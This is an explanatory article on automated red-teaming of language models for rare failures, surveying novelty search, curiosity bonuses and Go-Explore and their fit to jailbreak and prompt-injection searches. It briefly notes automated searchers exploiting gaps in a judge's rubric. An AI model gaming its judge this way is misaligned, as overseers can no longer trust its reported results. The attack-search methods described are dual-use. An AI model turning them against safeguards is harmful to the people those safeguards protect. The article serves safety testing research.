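# Searching for dangerous model behaviors when no reward signal points toward them

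## Rare failures and searches that get no feedback

Red-teaming means deliberately looking for inputs that make an AI system misbehave. Developers do it before releasing a model so that they can fix its weaknesses or at least know about them. People used to do most of this work by hand, writing prompts and reading the answers. Programs now do much of it, very often using a second language model that writes and tests more prompts than any team of people could.

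Some failures turn up quickly this way, but others are so rare that thousands of tests can go by without one. Rare failures still matter because a model in public use produces vastly more responses than the thousands that evaluators may look at. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* treats this gap as a major difficulty for safety testing. Rare failures are also hard to find with a program that learns from its results, because it has nothing to learn from until it finds its first one. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, met this problem long ago in mazes, video games and robot simulators, and they developed several ways around it. How well those methods carry over to language models depends a good deal on what the evaluator can score.

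### Red-teaming as a search

In automated red-teaming, a searcher sends an input, usually a text prompt, to the target, which is the model or system under test. A judge scores the target's response. The judge may be a classifier, another language model with written instructions, a fixed rule or a person. The searcher uses the score to choose its next inputs.

*Red-Bandit* (2025) defines the goal as finding the prompt p that maximizes r(T(p)), where T(p) is the target's response and r is the harm score. The stated goal of *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) is to discover as many prompts as possible that lead to a high score, but the usual training objective, the average score over the searcher's prompts, does not reward finding many different ones.

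*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the space of possible prompts exponentially large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 pieces. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try one by one.

*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of odd and harmful model responses, reports that automated searches often exploit gaps in the judge's instructions, especially when the behavior is hard to elicit. The first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, which was a false positive because no failure had occurred. False positives probably make up a larger share of the hits when real failures are rarer.

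*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the largest published effort of this kind, shows how much feedback a well-equipped searcher can have. It describes an OpenAI attacker model trained with computing power on the scale of some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The model specializes in prompt injection, planting instructions in material the target reads, such as a web page or a file. It receives a reward for causing a valid failure and zero for an attack that breaks the rules, for instance by altering something a real adversary could not reach. Many searchers get only the final score, but this attacker can also query the target repeatedly as it works, read the full responses and often see how probable the target's words were.

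### Sparse, deceptive and shaped rewards

A reward is *sparse* if it is zero almost everywhere and changes only when the search has succeeded. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that earns a reward only when it reaches the coffee machine. The robot may need to make a long series of correct movements before it receives any reward.

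The obvious fix, rewarding the robot for reducing its straight-line distance to the machine, may leave it stuck in a dead end, because every way out first takes it further from the machine. A reward is *deceptive* if increasing it leads the search away from the goal. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes a rescue robot whose rewards are both sparse and deceptive. The reward for finding survivors is sparse because there are few of them in a disaster area. If the designers also penalize damage to the robot, it may learn to stay where it is, since early exploration leads to damage much more often than to survivors.

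The straight-line distance is an example of a *shaping heuristic*, an extra score written by the evaluator that rises as a test gets closer to a failure. As Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) note in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, the heuristic for a simulated road crossing can be based on the distance by which the car misses the pedestrian. Distances between objects are easy to measure, but it is much less clear what lies halfway between a polite refusal and a dangerous answer. It could be a politer refusal or a vague answer, and an evaluator who guesses wrong has written a deceptive reward.

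A *descriptor* is the set of features used to compare or sort a search's results. For a prompt, it might be the harmful behavior the prompt aims at and the style of prompting, the two things that earlier work varied, according to *X-AgentRed* (2026). A descriptor records what kind of result the search found but not how harmful it was, so evaluators can often write one even when they cannot write a score for near misses. An *archive* is a store of earlier results from which the search starts again, such as the collections of attacks that *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) lists among the things red-teaming methods keep for reuse.

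### Why learning stalls

Suppose one try in 100,000 produces the failure and the searcher makes 64 tries in each training step. On average, the first success then comes after about 1,560 steps (100,000 / 64), and every try before it scores zero.

Those zeros are useless to the usual learning algorithms, which compare each try's reward with the average of its group. If one of 64 tries succeeds and earns a reward of 1, the average is 1/64. The success is 63/64 above the average and each failure is 1/64 below it, so the algorithm makes the successful prompt more likely and the others slightly less likely. If all 64 fail, the average is zero and so is every difference from it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about several common algorithms, noting that a task on which no try succeeds contributes no gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model. At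 step 1,560 the searcher is essentially the same model it was at step 1, so it has only been sampling at random while using the compute of a training run.

This problem gets much worse as the success rate falls. The figures below are for 64 independent tries per step, assuming no learning before the first success.

| Success rate per try | Average steps to first success | Chance of any success in 400 steps |
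|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 156 | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,560 | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 15,600 | 2.5% |

Individual runs can also differ widely from the averages by chance. At a success rate of one in 100,000 tries, 37% of runs would still have found nothing after 1,560 steps.

A single success is also not enough to learn from reliably. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio of learning from rare rewards. The signal is the average push that one try gives the model in some direction, and the noise is the typical size of such a push. When only successes earn a reward, the ratio cannot exceed the square root of the success probability. For a success probability of one in 100,000, the limit is about 0.003. Averaging over n tries improves the ratio by a factor of √n, so raising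 it to 1 takes roughly 100,000 tries.

The source of the rarity also matters. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled response to it shows the behavior. An overall rate of one in 100,000 could mean that every prompt has that elicitation probability, in which case no prompt is better than another and the searcher has nothing to learn. Or it could mean that one prompt in 100,000 works every time, in which case the first find is very useful because the searcher can reuse and vary that prompt.

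In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) observed this stall when searching for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. For each target model, they picked behaviors that had not appeared once in about 5,100 tries by a searcher without reinforcement learning. They then trained searchers directly against the target for 400 steps of 64 prompts, or 25,600 tries. In 11 of 12 combinations of behavior and target, the trained searchers had no successes in the final test. The judge scored responses from 0 to 100, but nearly all early prompts met a refusal, which scores zero, so the scores gave the searchers little guidance.

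In the twelfth combination, 16% of the trained searchers' prompts succeeded on average. This is possible despite a run of 5,100 failures because the true success rate could still have been as high as about one in 1,700, which would produce a success about every 27 steps. Partial credit for incomplete answers may also have helped.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, met the same barrier outside red-teaming. They gave a small language model a path-finding puzzle, a star-shaped graph with ten branches of length ten, which it never solved. A standard algorithm failed, as expected. Three methods intended for such conditions also failed: one that assigned credit to individual reasoning steps, one that rewarded progress, and one that encouraged varied answers. The first two estimate the value of a partial answer by completing it many times and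 counting the successes. No completions succeeded, so their supposedly dense rewards were also zero. Using a stronger model to complete the answers for the progress method made the rewards non-zero, but training still failed.

Mixing easier puzzles into the training set did work, but only when those puzzles were suitable. When the mix included two-branch puzzles, the model often explored two branches and then committed to an answer, which isn't enough when there are ten. The study covers one puzzle and one small model, with runs generally capped at 1,000 steps or 24 hours, so it cannot show that the failed methods would never have worked. It does show that a method meant to give dense feedback can still depend on occasional successes. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to failed training runs, recommends giving partial credit when the reward stays at zero, which assumes someone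 can say what deserves it.

### Three situations that look alike

Papers on automated red-teaming often speak of "exploration" without separating three quite different difficulties.

Some searches have a graded score and find failures, but then keep finding the same ones. Hong and colleagues worked on this problem. Their judge was a classifier that gave each response a probability of being toxic, so the searcher could tell which prompts came closer to producing a toxic response. Ordinary training reinforced the few prompts that worked and quickly settled on them. The purpose of exploration here is to find more of the failures.

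Other searches have *unscored near misses*, meaning that the evaluator can recognize a success but cannot rank the failures by how close they came. The stalled-learning calculation applies in full here. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about work at the research organization Transluce, Schwettmann said her group built a smoother score because the reward for very rare behaviors is sparse. Finding a usable score for near misses can therefore fix the problem.

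The hardest case is the *unnamed failure*, where nobody has said what the failure looks like. An auditor must determine whether anything is wrong with a model. A judge has no agreed definition of success to check against, so the search lacks even a sparse reward. In one WeirdChat entry, for example, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash was asked in English about sacrificing one passenger to save an overcrowded lifeboat and answered in Russian, which few evaluators would have thought to test for. WeirdChat only partly fits this case, however, because Chowdhury and colleagues scored each behavior against a written rubric.

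Each of the ten cases in the following sections belongs mainly under one of these three headings. The distinction affects how much a result proves. If a method finds many new prompts that elicit toxic responses from a model that is toxic fairly often, that is evidence about coverage. It is weak evidence that the method would find a behavior that appears once in 100,000 tries, when every try before that scores zero.

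### Four families of method

Four families of methods use a measure of difference when no useful score is available, so each requires someone to decide which differences count.

Novelty search ignores the goal score and rewards results that differ from those already found. It may reach the goal by a route that a goal score would have discouraged, because it keeps finding new kinds of results.

Curiosity bonuses add a reward for reaching something new or hard to predict, which gives the learning algorithm feedback while the main reward is still zero. The bonus shrinks as the searcher returns to what it has already seen.

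Go-Explore keeps an archive of the states it has visited and groups similar states into cells. It picks a stored state, returns to it without exploring along the way, and then explores from there.

Quality-diversity search looks for the best example of each kind, using descriptors to assign every result to a cell. In its common form, it makes new candidates by altering stored ones and adds a candidate to the archive if its cell is empty or the candidate scores higher than the result already there.

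## Novelty search in a maze with a misleading goal score

Novelty search comes from evolutionary robotics, where researchers improve a robot's controller through repeated selection and random change. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested it on a simulated robot that had to find the exit of a maze. In some runs they selected the controllers that brought the robot closest to the exit, and in others the controllers that brought it somewhere new. The maze is a clear case of a deceptive reward because the dead ends are visible on the map.

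### The robot and its mazes

A small neural network controls the robot. Its inputs are six readings of the distance to nearby walls and four signals that give the rough direction of the exit. Its two outputs turn the robot and move it forward or back. Lehman and Stanley searched for a network that could drive the robot to the exit within a fixed time, which is harder than finding a route on a map. They evolved populations of 250 networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections.

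The goal score was a constant minus the robot's straight-line distance from the exit at the end of its run. Both mazes had dead ends leading towards the exit. In the medium maze, a robot could outscore the best dead end by getting partway along a more difficult, winding route. In the hard maze, the search had to pass through much lower-scoring areas before it could reach the exit.

### The algorithm and the novelty formula

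Novelty search keeps the evolutionary algorithm and replaces only the score:

1. Run each new network in the maze and record where the robot ends up.
2. Stop if a robot has finished within five units of the exit.
3. Compare each end position with those of the current population and the archive, and give it a novelty score.
4. Add the end position to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold.
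5. Breed new networks from the most novel ones, with random changes, and go back to step 1.

Novelty search uses the exit only in step 2, as the condition for stopping. It therefore still needs a judge, but a yes-or-no judge is enough, so the search can work even when near misses get no score.

The novelty of a result x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbors, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

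Lehman and Stanley set k to 15 and used the squared straight-line distance between end positions. A smaller example with k = 3 shows how the two scores come apart. Suppose the exit is at (0, 10), just behind the wall of a dead end. Three earlier robots finished in the dead end, at (0, 8), (1, 8) and (0, 7), and a fourth finished at (4, 2). The next robot could finish in one of two places:

| End position | Distance from exit | Squared distances to 3 nearest results | Novelty |
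|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 7), in the dead end | 3.2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1.3 |
| (7, 2), far from the exit | 10.6 | 9, 72, 74 | 51.7 |

Unlike the goal score, which favors the dead end, novelty favors the distant spot, but only until more robots finish nearby. Once three more have finished at (6, 2), (8, 2) and (7, 3), another robot finishing at (7, 2) has a novelty of only 1, so the search moves on.

In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) tested whether this constant updating matters. Partway through runs in the hard maze, they replaced the population with random networks and froze the set of earlier results used for comparison. The new networks' offspring then covered little of the maze. When they instead let the comparison set keep changing after the restart, coverage quickly recovered.

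### What the runs found

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. They also included a control that chose parents at random.

| Basis for selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nearness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty of end position | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, choosing parents by goal score worked no better than choosing them at random. Novelty search took about 35,000 evaluations on average when it succeeded. In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations, compared with 56,000 for search by goal score.

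The comparison is fair because both scores used only the robot's end position and all the NEAT settings were the same. Novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs with its archive capped at 250 entries, so the archive didn't need to grow without limit.

### Why end position is a good descriptor

The descriptor in these experiments is two numbers, the coordinates of the robot's end position. Many different networks drive the robot to the same spot, and novelty search treats them all as one result. The walls also limit where the robot can go. Once earlier robots have reached all the easy places, a robot can finish somewhere new only by getting around a wall that stopped them, and reaching the exit takes the same skill.

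Lehman and Stanley tested the role of the walls by removing two of the outer ones, which let the robot wander off into empty space. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and search guided by the goal score solved it in 2, which is not a significant difference. A robot could now score as novel by leaving the maze in a slightly different direction each time, without learning anything about the inside.

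The choice of descriptor matters just as much. Doncieux and colleagues point out that the robot's final orientation would be a poor descriptor, because a robot can face every direction by spinning on the spot. Lehman and Stanley tried using the goal score itself, so that a robot earned novelty for finishing at an unusual distance from the exit. This version solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. It did worse than the version using end position because it treats robots at the same distance from the exit as identical, even if one is in a dead end and the other is on the way out.

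Recording end positions less precisely did much less damage. Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a four-by-four grid and counted all end positions in a square as the same, which kept distant positions distinct. Novelty search still solved the maze, though it took about 117,000 evaluations on average.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, separated the effect of a descriptor space's size from the effect of which behaviors it merges. Their search had to move a point between opposite corners of a 100-by-100 grid. Folding the grid along the diagonal from start to goal merges mirror-image cells, which are equally likely to lead to the goal. This reduced the average number of evaluations from about 63,000 to 27,000. Folding it along the other diagonal gives a descriptor space of the same size but merges the start with the goal, and only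 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good descriptor may be as hard as solving the original problem, even though finding one doesn't require a score for near misses.

### The objection about large spaces

In a large descriptor space, novelty search could keep finding new results indefinitely without coming near the one that matters, because there are far more new results than useful ones.

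Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx make this worry more precise with a theoretical model in *Novelty search* (2019). They assert that in the long run the method behaves like uniform random search in the descriptor space, so equal areas of the space end up with equal shares of the results. This is useful because nobody can sample that space directly. A researcher can pick a random network but not a random end position, and most random networks may end up in the same few places. The three researchers checked their model on one standard experiment. The later hard-maze runs by Doncieux and colleagues fit it fairly well, as the offspring soon reached almost every accessible part of the maze and spread more evenly than those of the other methods tested.

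If the account is right, the difficulty of a search depends on how much of the descriptor space the goal takes up. If a maze is divided into 50 × 50 = 2,500 cells and the exit fills one of them, a uniform search lands there about once in 2,500 tries, even if only one random network in a million would reach it. With six independent features instead of two, each split into 50 intervals, there are 50⁶ cells, or about 15.6 billion, and the advantage over sampling random networks is gone. The account also describes only where the search eventually settles, so it doesn't guarantee how quickly the search gets there.

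In *Desperately Searching for Something*, Bowman and Grindrod (2022) argue that a search with an archive should do better than uniform sampling because it can avoid places it has already been. Their tests show that this quickly gets harder as the number of dimensions grows. They grew archives by randomly altering stored points and keeping the results that were far enough from all the others, then measured the share of the space filled by equal balls around the stored points. That share fell from 0.43 in two dimensions to 0.005 in six, where the best possible arrangement would fill 0.37. The tests measured only coverage, not whether a search would find a particular goal.

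Lehman and Stanley had some evidence against the objection. Novelty search solved the hard maze about as quickly as before when they used a descriptor of 400 numbers, made from 200 recordings of the robot's position during each run. They also tried a two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could, and the descriptor was its position at each second. Over 50 runs, novelty search averaged 4.04 meters, compared with 2.88 meters for selection by distance walked.

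They suggested that NEAT helped by trying simple networks first, since erratic movements usually take a more complex network. Another explanation, from Kistemaker and Whiteson, is that the 400 numbers were far from independent, because a robot's position at one moment depends heavily on its position the moment before. This correlation was high in the hard maze and lower in the medium maze, where a descriptor with only the end position beat one with eight positions. In their grid problem, where the extra features were independent and irrelevant, 21 of 70 runs failed with two irrelevant points in the descriptor and 29 of 70 with three.

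So the number of independent ways results can differ seems to matter more than the length of the descriptor. One star-shaped maze didn't fit this pattern, because eight positions worked better than one despite a fairly low correlation. Kistemaker and Whiteson suspect that many robots got stuck in its narrow corridors, so that networks with quite different prospects ended in nearly the same position.

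### What would the end position be in a language model?

In red-teaming, the searcher changes the prompt, so the prompt corresponds to the robot's network and the target's response corresponds to the robot's run through the maze. A short description of the response would correspond to the robot's end position.

Comparing prompts instead would be easier, but it would be like comparing networks without running them. Shelar and Desell (2026) note in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* that a difference between two prompt texts does not show that the target behaves differently.

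One candidate is an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *ExTra* (2026) trains language models to reason with a method that rewards answers whose embeddings differ from those of earlier answers. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) takes the numbers from inside the model and applies nearly the same formula as Lehman and Stanley, with k = 16. A small model trained with this novelty reward averaged 47.4% on five sets of mathematics problems, against 45.6% without it. Simply training for four times as many steps gave 47.3%, so the benefit of the novelty reward is unclear.

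Both methods give the novelty reward only to correct answers. *ExTra* does this to avoid encouraging a variety of wrong ones. Under the same rule, a search that hasn't yet succeeded would get no novelty reward either.

Without such a rule, a chatbot could give harmless answers about one subject after another, and each new subject would count as a new end position. The search would have no limit, as in the maze with its outer walls removed. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reports better results than random sampling on most combinations of model and task, but it also describes measuring novelty in so large a space as a central challenge.

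An evaluator could shrink the space by recording only a few features, but would then have to guess which ones will reveal a failure. For example, the Russian answer to an English question about a lifeboat in the previous section would stand out if the descriptor included the response's language, but would look ordinary if it included only the topic. Using the harm score as the descriptor would not help much either, because refusals all score zero, so none is novel relative to the others.

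Model responses vary by chance, a difficulty that the maze experiments largely avoid. If a prompt elicits a dangerous behavior 1% of the time, a search that tries it once will probably get a harmless response and drop the prompt.

A brief literature search found no experiment that looked for a language model's failures using novelty alone, with no harm score, but the search was too short to rule one out. The closest case by method is *Evolve to Inspire* (2025), which applies novelty search to an image generator to get more varied pictures. Shelar and Desell's work is closer in purpose. It evolves prompts against a language model and groups similar ones to keep the population varied, but it still uses a moderation tool's harm score to measure fitness.

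## Curiosity bonuses and Go-Explore in Montezuma's Revenge

Novelty search starts every run from the beginning, which makes it harder to reach a goal that requires hundreds of correct moves. Reinforcement learning researchers used curiosity bonuses and Go-Explore for such problems, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was the standard test for both.

### A game with few rewards

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and treasure in a series of chambers while avoiding traps and enemies. Salimans and Chen (2018) report in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that random actions earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. Early neural-network agents that did well on many other Atari games couldn't reliably leave the first room, which made the game an obvious test for exploration methods.

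With enough play, though, even an agent with no exploration method finds some rewards. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran most of the experiments in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* for about 490 million steps, in which random play would earn roughly 1,000 rewards. A standard learning algorithm averaged 2,497 points under these conditions, about half the human average of 4,753.

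Getting any further is harder. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with perfect play, and the obstacles between them are deadly. The first level has 24 rooms, four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once, and the last room lies behind two doors. The player therefore has to leave two doors unopened, though they are easier to find and opening them would earn points immediately. This makes the reward deceptive as well as sparse.

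Researchers often test the same methods on Pitfall, another Atari game, which has only 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms. Many actions there reduce the score by a few points, so most algorithms learn not to move.

### Rewarding an agent for new states

A curiosity bonus changes the reward at each step from e to

r = e + i

where e is the game's own reward and i is the bonus. In the simplest version, the bonus depends on how often the agent has visited the current state s:

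i = 1/√n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of visits. The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

Counting works well when there are few states. But on a game screen, a few changed pixels make a new state, so nearly every state has a count of one and the bonus no longer distinguishes between them. Some methods instead use *pseudo-counts*, which estimate how often the agent has seen similar states. The best early agent to use them, in 2016, reached 15 rooms and a top score of 6,600.

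Random network distillation, or RND, replaces the count with a prediction error. It uses two neural networks that both take the screen image x as input. The first, f, has random settings that never change. The second, f̂, learns to reproduce the first one's output on the images that the agent sees. The bonus is the squared distance between the two outputs:

i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The random network's output is meaningless in itself and only gives the second network something to learn. A network usually makes smaller errors on images like those it has trained on. Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits by training the second network mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

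An agent trained with both the RND bonus and the game's rewards averaged 8,152 points on Montezuma's Revenge. One longer run visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once. Agents trained on the bonus alone still found more than half the rooms, and one found 21. They also scored points, because new rooms often lie behind locked doors and the keys that open them are worth points. In red-teaming, there may be no such connection between novelty and harm.

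The RND agents rarely saved their keys for the last two doors, because the bonus for doing so was too small to offset the points they would lose. Once they had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often spent their time on dangerous stunts such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus for such moments stays high because they are hard to reach and therefore remain rare in an agent's experience.

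### The noisy TV

Other curiosity bonuses are based on prediction error. A network predicts the next screen from the current screen and the agent's action, and its error becomes the agent's bonus. This fails when the agent finds something impossible to predict. In the usual thought experiment, the agent finds a television showing static and can collect the bonus indefinitely by watching it. A coin that the agent can keep flipping would have the same effect.

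Burda and colleagues saw this happen in Montezuma's Revenge. They used a version with *sticky actions*, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random. When the character is near the boundary between two rooms, its next step may or may not take it across, so the next screen is unpredictable. An agent with this kind of bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and averaged 400 points, far fewer than the agent with no bonus.

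RND avoids this because the random network always gives the same output for the same image, and the second network doesn't have to predict the next image. Once both rooms are familiar, the agent earns almost no bonus for moving between them. This protection probably has limits, since real static would keep producing new images, and the second network's error would fall only if it learned to treat them all alike.

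### Detachment and derailment

In *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems*, Lehman, Clune and Stanley (2018) argued that curiosity bonuses have a basic weakness they called *detachment*, in which an agent loses track of the most promising place to explore. They described an agent standing between the entrances to two mazes. The agent explores half of the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze would still earn a bonus, but the agent has used up the bonus on the path that leads there. It may also have forgotten the way, because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones.

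The second fault, *derailment*, occurs when exploration keeps the agent from returning to a place that is hard to reach. Most algorithms explore by adding randomness to the agent's actions throughout a run, including on the way back. If the way back takes 100 exact moves and each has a 5% chance of being replaced by a random action that ruins the attempt, the agent will get back only 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). Reducing the randomness makes returning easier, but the agent then explores less once it arrives.

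Ecoffet and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf, with a reward only for success. Their count-based agent used the same cells as Go-Explore. Even with 50 times as many frames, it reached only a fraction of the cells and never earned the reward. It got bonuses for touching the object but didn't learn to grasp it reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attributed mainly to derailment. Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach all four shelves. Only Go-Explore could reset the simulator, so the comparison shows the combined effect of the archive and the resets.

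### The two phases of Go-Explore

In the first phase, Go-Explore builds its archive by repeating four steps:

1. **Choose a cell.** In the Atari version that used only screen images, a cell's chance of selection is proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of earlier exploration steps that visited it.
2. **Return to it.** The program loads a saved copy of the game at that point, so nothing can go wrong on the way.
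3. **Explore from it.** The program takes 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the character keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. **Store the results.** The program adds any new cells to the archive, along with the actions that led to them. If it reaches a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old entry.

The weight in step 1 has nearly the same form as the count-based bonus, but it affects where the search starts rather than an agent's reward. No agent is learning during this phase, because the search explores only by taking random actions.

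The first phase produces a list of actions that works only if the game responds exactly as it did before. The second phase, *robustification*, uses the best runs as demonstrations to train a neural network that handles variation. It uses a modified version of Salimans and Chen's method, which starts practice near the end of a demonstration, where the reward is close, and moves the starting point back as the network improves. The game uses sticky actions during this training, so memorizing the list isn't enough.

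### A lock with six steps

A combination lock shows how many tries returning can save. Suppose the lock has six steps with ten choices at each, and only one choice per step is correct. Guessing whole sequences at random takes a million tries on average. If the searcher can always return to the furthest correct step and try one choice from there, each step takes ten tries on average, so the whole lock takes about 60.

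The searcher can succeed without tracking which position is furthest. If it picks at random from the k positions it has reached, it has a 1 in k chance of picking the newest one and then a 1 in 10 chance of making the right choice from there. That step takes 10k tries on average, and all six steps take 10 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 210 tries.

Go-Explore needs cells that separate correct choices from wrong ones. If the lock looks the same after every choice until it opens, all its positions share one cell. The archive then never grows beyond the start, and the searcher has to guess six choices in a row, which takes a million tries. If the cells instead record every choice, right or wrong, each mistake gets a new cell, and the archive can fill up with about 1.1 million sequences (10 + 100 + … + 10⁶).

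A search for rare failures in a language model could use cells that are too coarse or too fine. If all refusals share one cell, the search can't build on a prompt that came closer to succeeding. If every wording of a refusal gets its own cell, the archive fills up with refusals.

For Atari, the simplest cells are shrunken screen images. One early version reduced the screen to 11 by 8 gray squares with eight levels of brightness, so that similar screens became identical. Ecoffet and colleagues later had the program choose the amount of shrinking itself by maximizing

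O = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where H measures how evenly a sample of recent screens is spread over the cells, n is the number of cells and T is a target number. This score doesn't involve the game's rewards, so it can stop the program from putting everything in one cell or giving each screen its own. But it has no information about which differences between screens matter for progress.

Go-Explore's results on Pitfall depended on how it grouped game states into cells. The 2018 version, which used shrunken images to define cells, found 22 rooms but no rewards. Lehman and colleagues thought this was because rooms in different parts of the game can look identical, so Go-Explore merged them into the same cells. When they defined cells by room number and position instead, Go-Explore visited all 255 rooms and collected more than 60,000 points during exploration.

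### Scores with and without game knowledge

Descriptions such as room number and position are *domain knowledge*, meaning someone has decided what matters in this game. For Montezuma's Revenge, the cells also included the level and the keys the character was holding. The program extracted all of this from the screen. The table compares average scores from Burda and colleagues and from the 2020 preprint by Ecoffet and colleagues.

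| Method | Domain knowledge | Resets during training | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, no bonus | No | No | 2,497 | 0 |
| RND | No | No | 8,152 | −3 |
| Go-Explore | No | Yes | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore | Yes | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore with learned returns | Yes | No | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human | | | 4,753 | 6,464 |

Domain knowledge raised Go-Explore's score on Montezuma's Revenge about fortyfold, to above the human world record of 1.2 million. Domain knowledge helped curiosity bonuses much less. According to Burda and colleagues, earlier methods with bonuses hand-built from the game's internal memory still scored below the average human.

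Go-Explore also used more computing power. The version without domain knowledge used about 30 billion frames across ten exploration runs and the second phase, compared with 2 billion for the RND score in the table. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap in scores, because a larger RND experiment with 16 billion frames averaged only 10,070 points.

### Can Go-Explore work without resets?

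When Lehman and colleagues announced Go-Explore in November 2018, they reported an average of 469,209 points on Montezuma's Revenge with domain knowledge. Other researchers objected that the comparison with earlier methods was unfair. Go-Explore had explored a version of the game with no randomness, which it could save and reload, while RND was trained with sticky actions throughout. The test of the final networks was also fairly easy, since the only randomness was a delay of up to 30 idle actions at the start.

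On the harder test, which used sticky actions, the average score fell to 72,543. It rose to 281,264 after the team added sticky actions to the second phase. Both scores were still well above the previous record.

Lehman and colleagues argued that using resets during the search is acceptable if the final network works under realistic conditions. Most reinforcement learning takes place in simulators anyway, and nearly all simulators allow resets. They conceded that some agents have to learn directly in the real world, and that RND still held the record for versions of the game with randomness during training. Resets also saved time, since Go-Explore solved the first level 45 times faster by reloading the game than by replaying the actions.

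In a 2021 Nature paper, Ecoffet and colleagues presented a version of Go-Explore that has to play its way back to a cell. A neural network learns to follow the best known route, with a small reward for each cell it reaches along the way. Once it arrives, the network can also head for new cells instead of taking random actions, and it found about four times as many new cells this way.

In the preprint, this version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, so Go-Explore's success doesn't depend entirely on resets. But this version used domain knowledge, which RND did not, and the preprint gives no score for learned returns with cells made from shrunken images. It is therefore unclear how much of the lead over RND comes from the archive and how much from better cells.

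The objection often matters less for testing AI systems, because testers can usually reset a driving simulator or a software agent's test environment. Researchers have since used Go-Explore to look for simulated car crashes and for unsafe behavior in agents that use tools.

### Letting a language model decide what is interesting

Go-Explore still needs someone to design its cells. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses a language model, mostly GPT-4, to do this work. Given a short description of the task and a list of stored states, the model picks the most promising state. It then chooses which actions to try from there and judges whether each new state is "interestingly new" enough to keep. In some tasks, the program instead stores every new state first, and the model then selects which to discard.

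Lu and colleagues tested the method on text and image tasks, including a number puzzle, a grid world and several text adventures. They also replaced the model's decisions one at a time to see which ones mattered, using random choices for most decisions and storing everything for the archive. The table gives the success rates on three of the tasks.

| Version | Number puzzle | Placing an object in a grid world | Cooking game |
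|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
| Random choice of stored state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Everything stored | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Original Go-Explore with visit counts | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Random actions hurt performance most in all three tasks, so much of the method's advantage comes from GPT-4 knowing how to act in such games. The choice of stored states and the filtering of the archive seem to help mainly in the two longer tasks, but some of the differences could be due to chance because each of those tasks had only 25 runs. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the original Go-Explore, which was designed for millions or billions of steps, because each run on the puzzle and the grid world had at most 250.

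Lu and colleagues hope that a language model will recognize valuable discoveries that no designer would have anticipated. Their experiments are weak evidence for this, since every task had a stated goal and the prompt told the model to look for states that were relevant to the task or could lead to further progress. The model was therefore estimating how close each state was to success, much as a hand-written shaping heuristic does. An auditor looking for a failure they can't specify in advance would have no such goal to put in the prompt.

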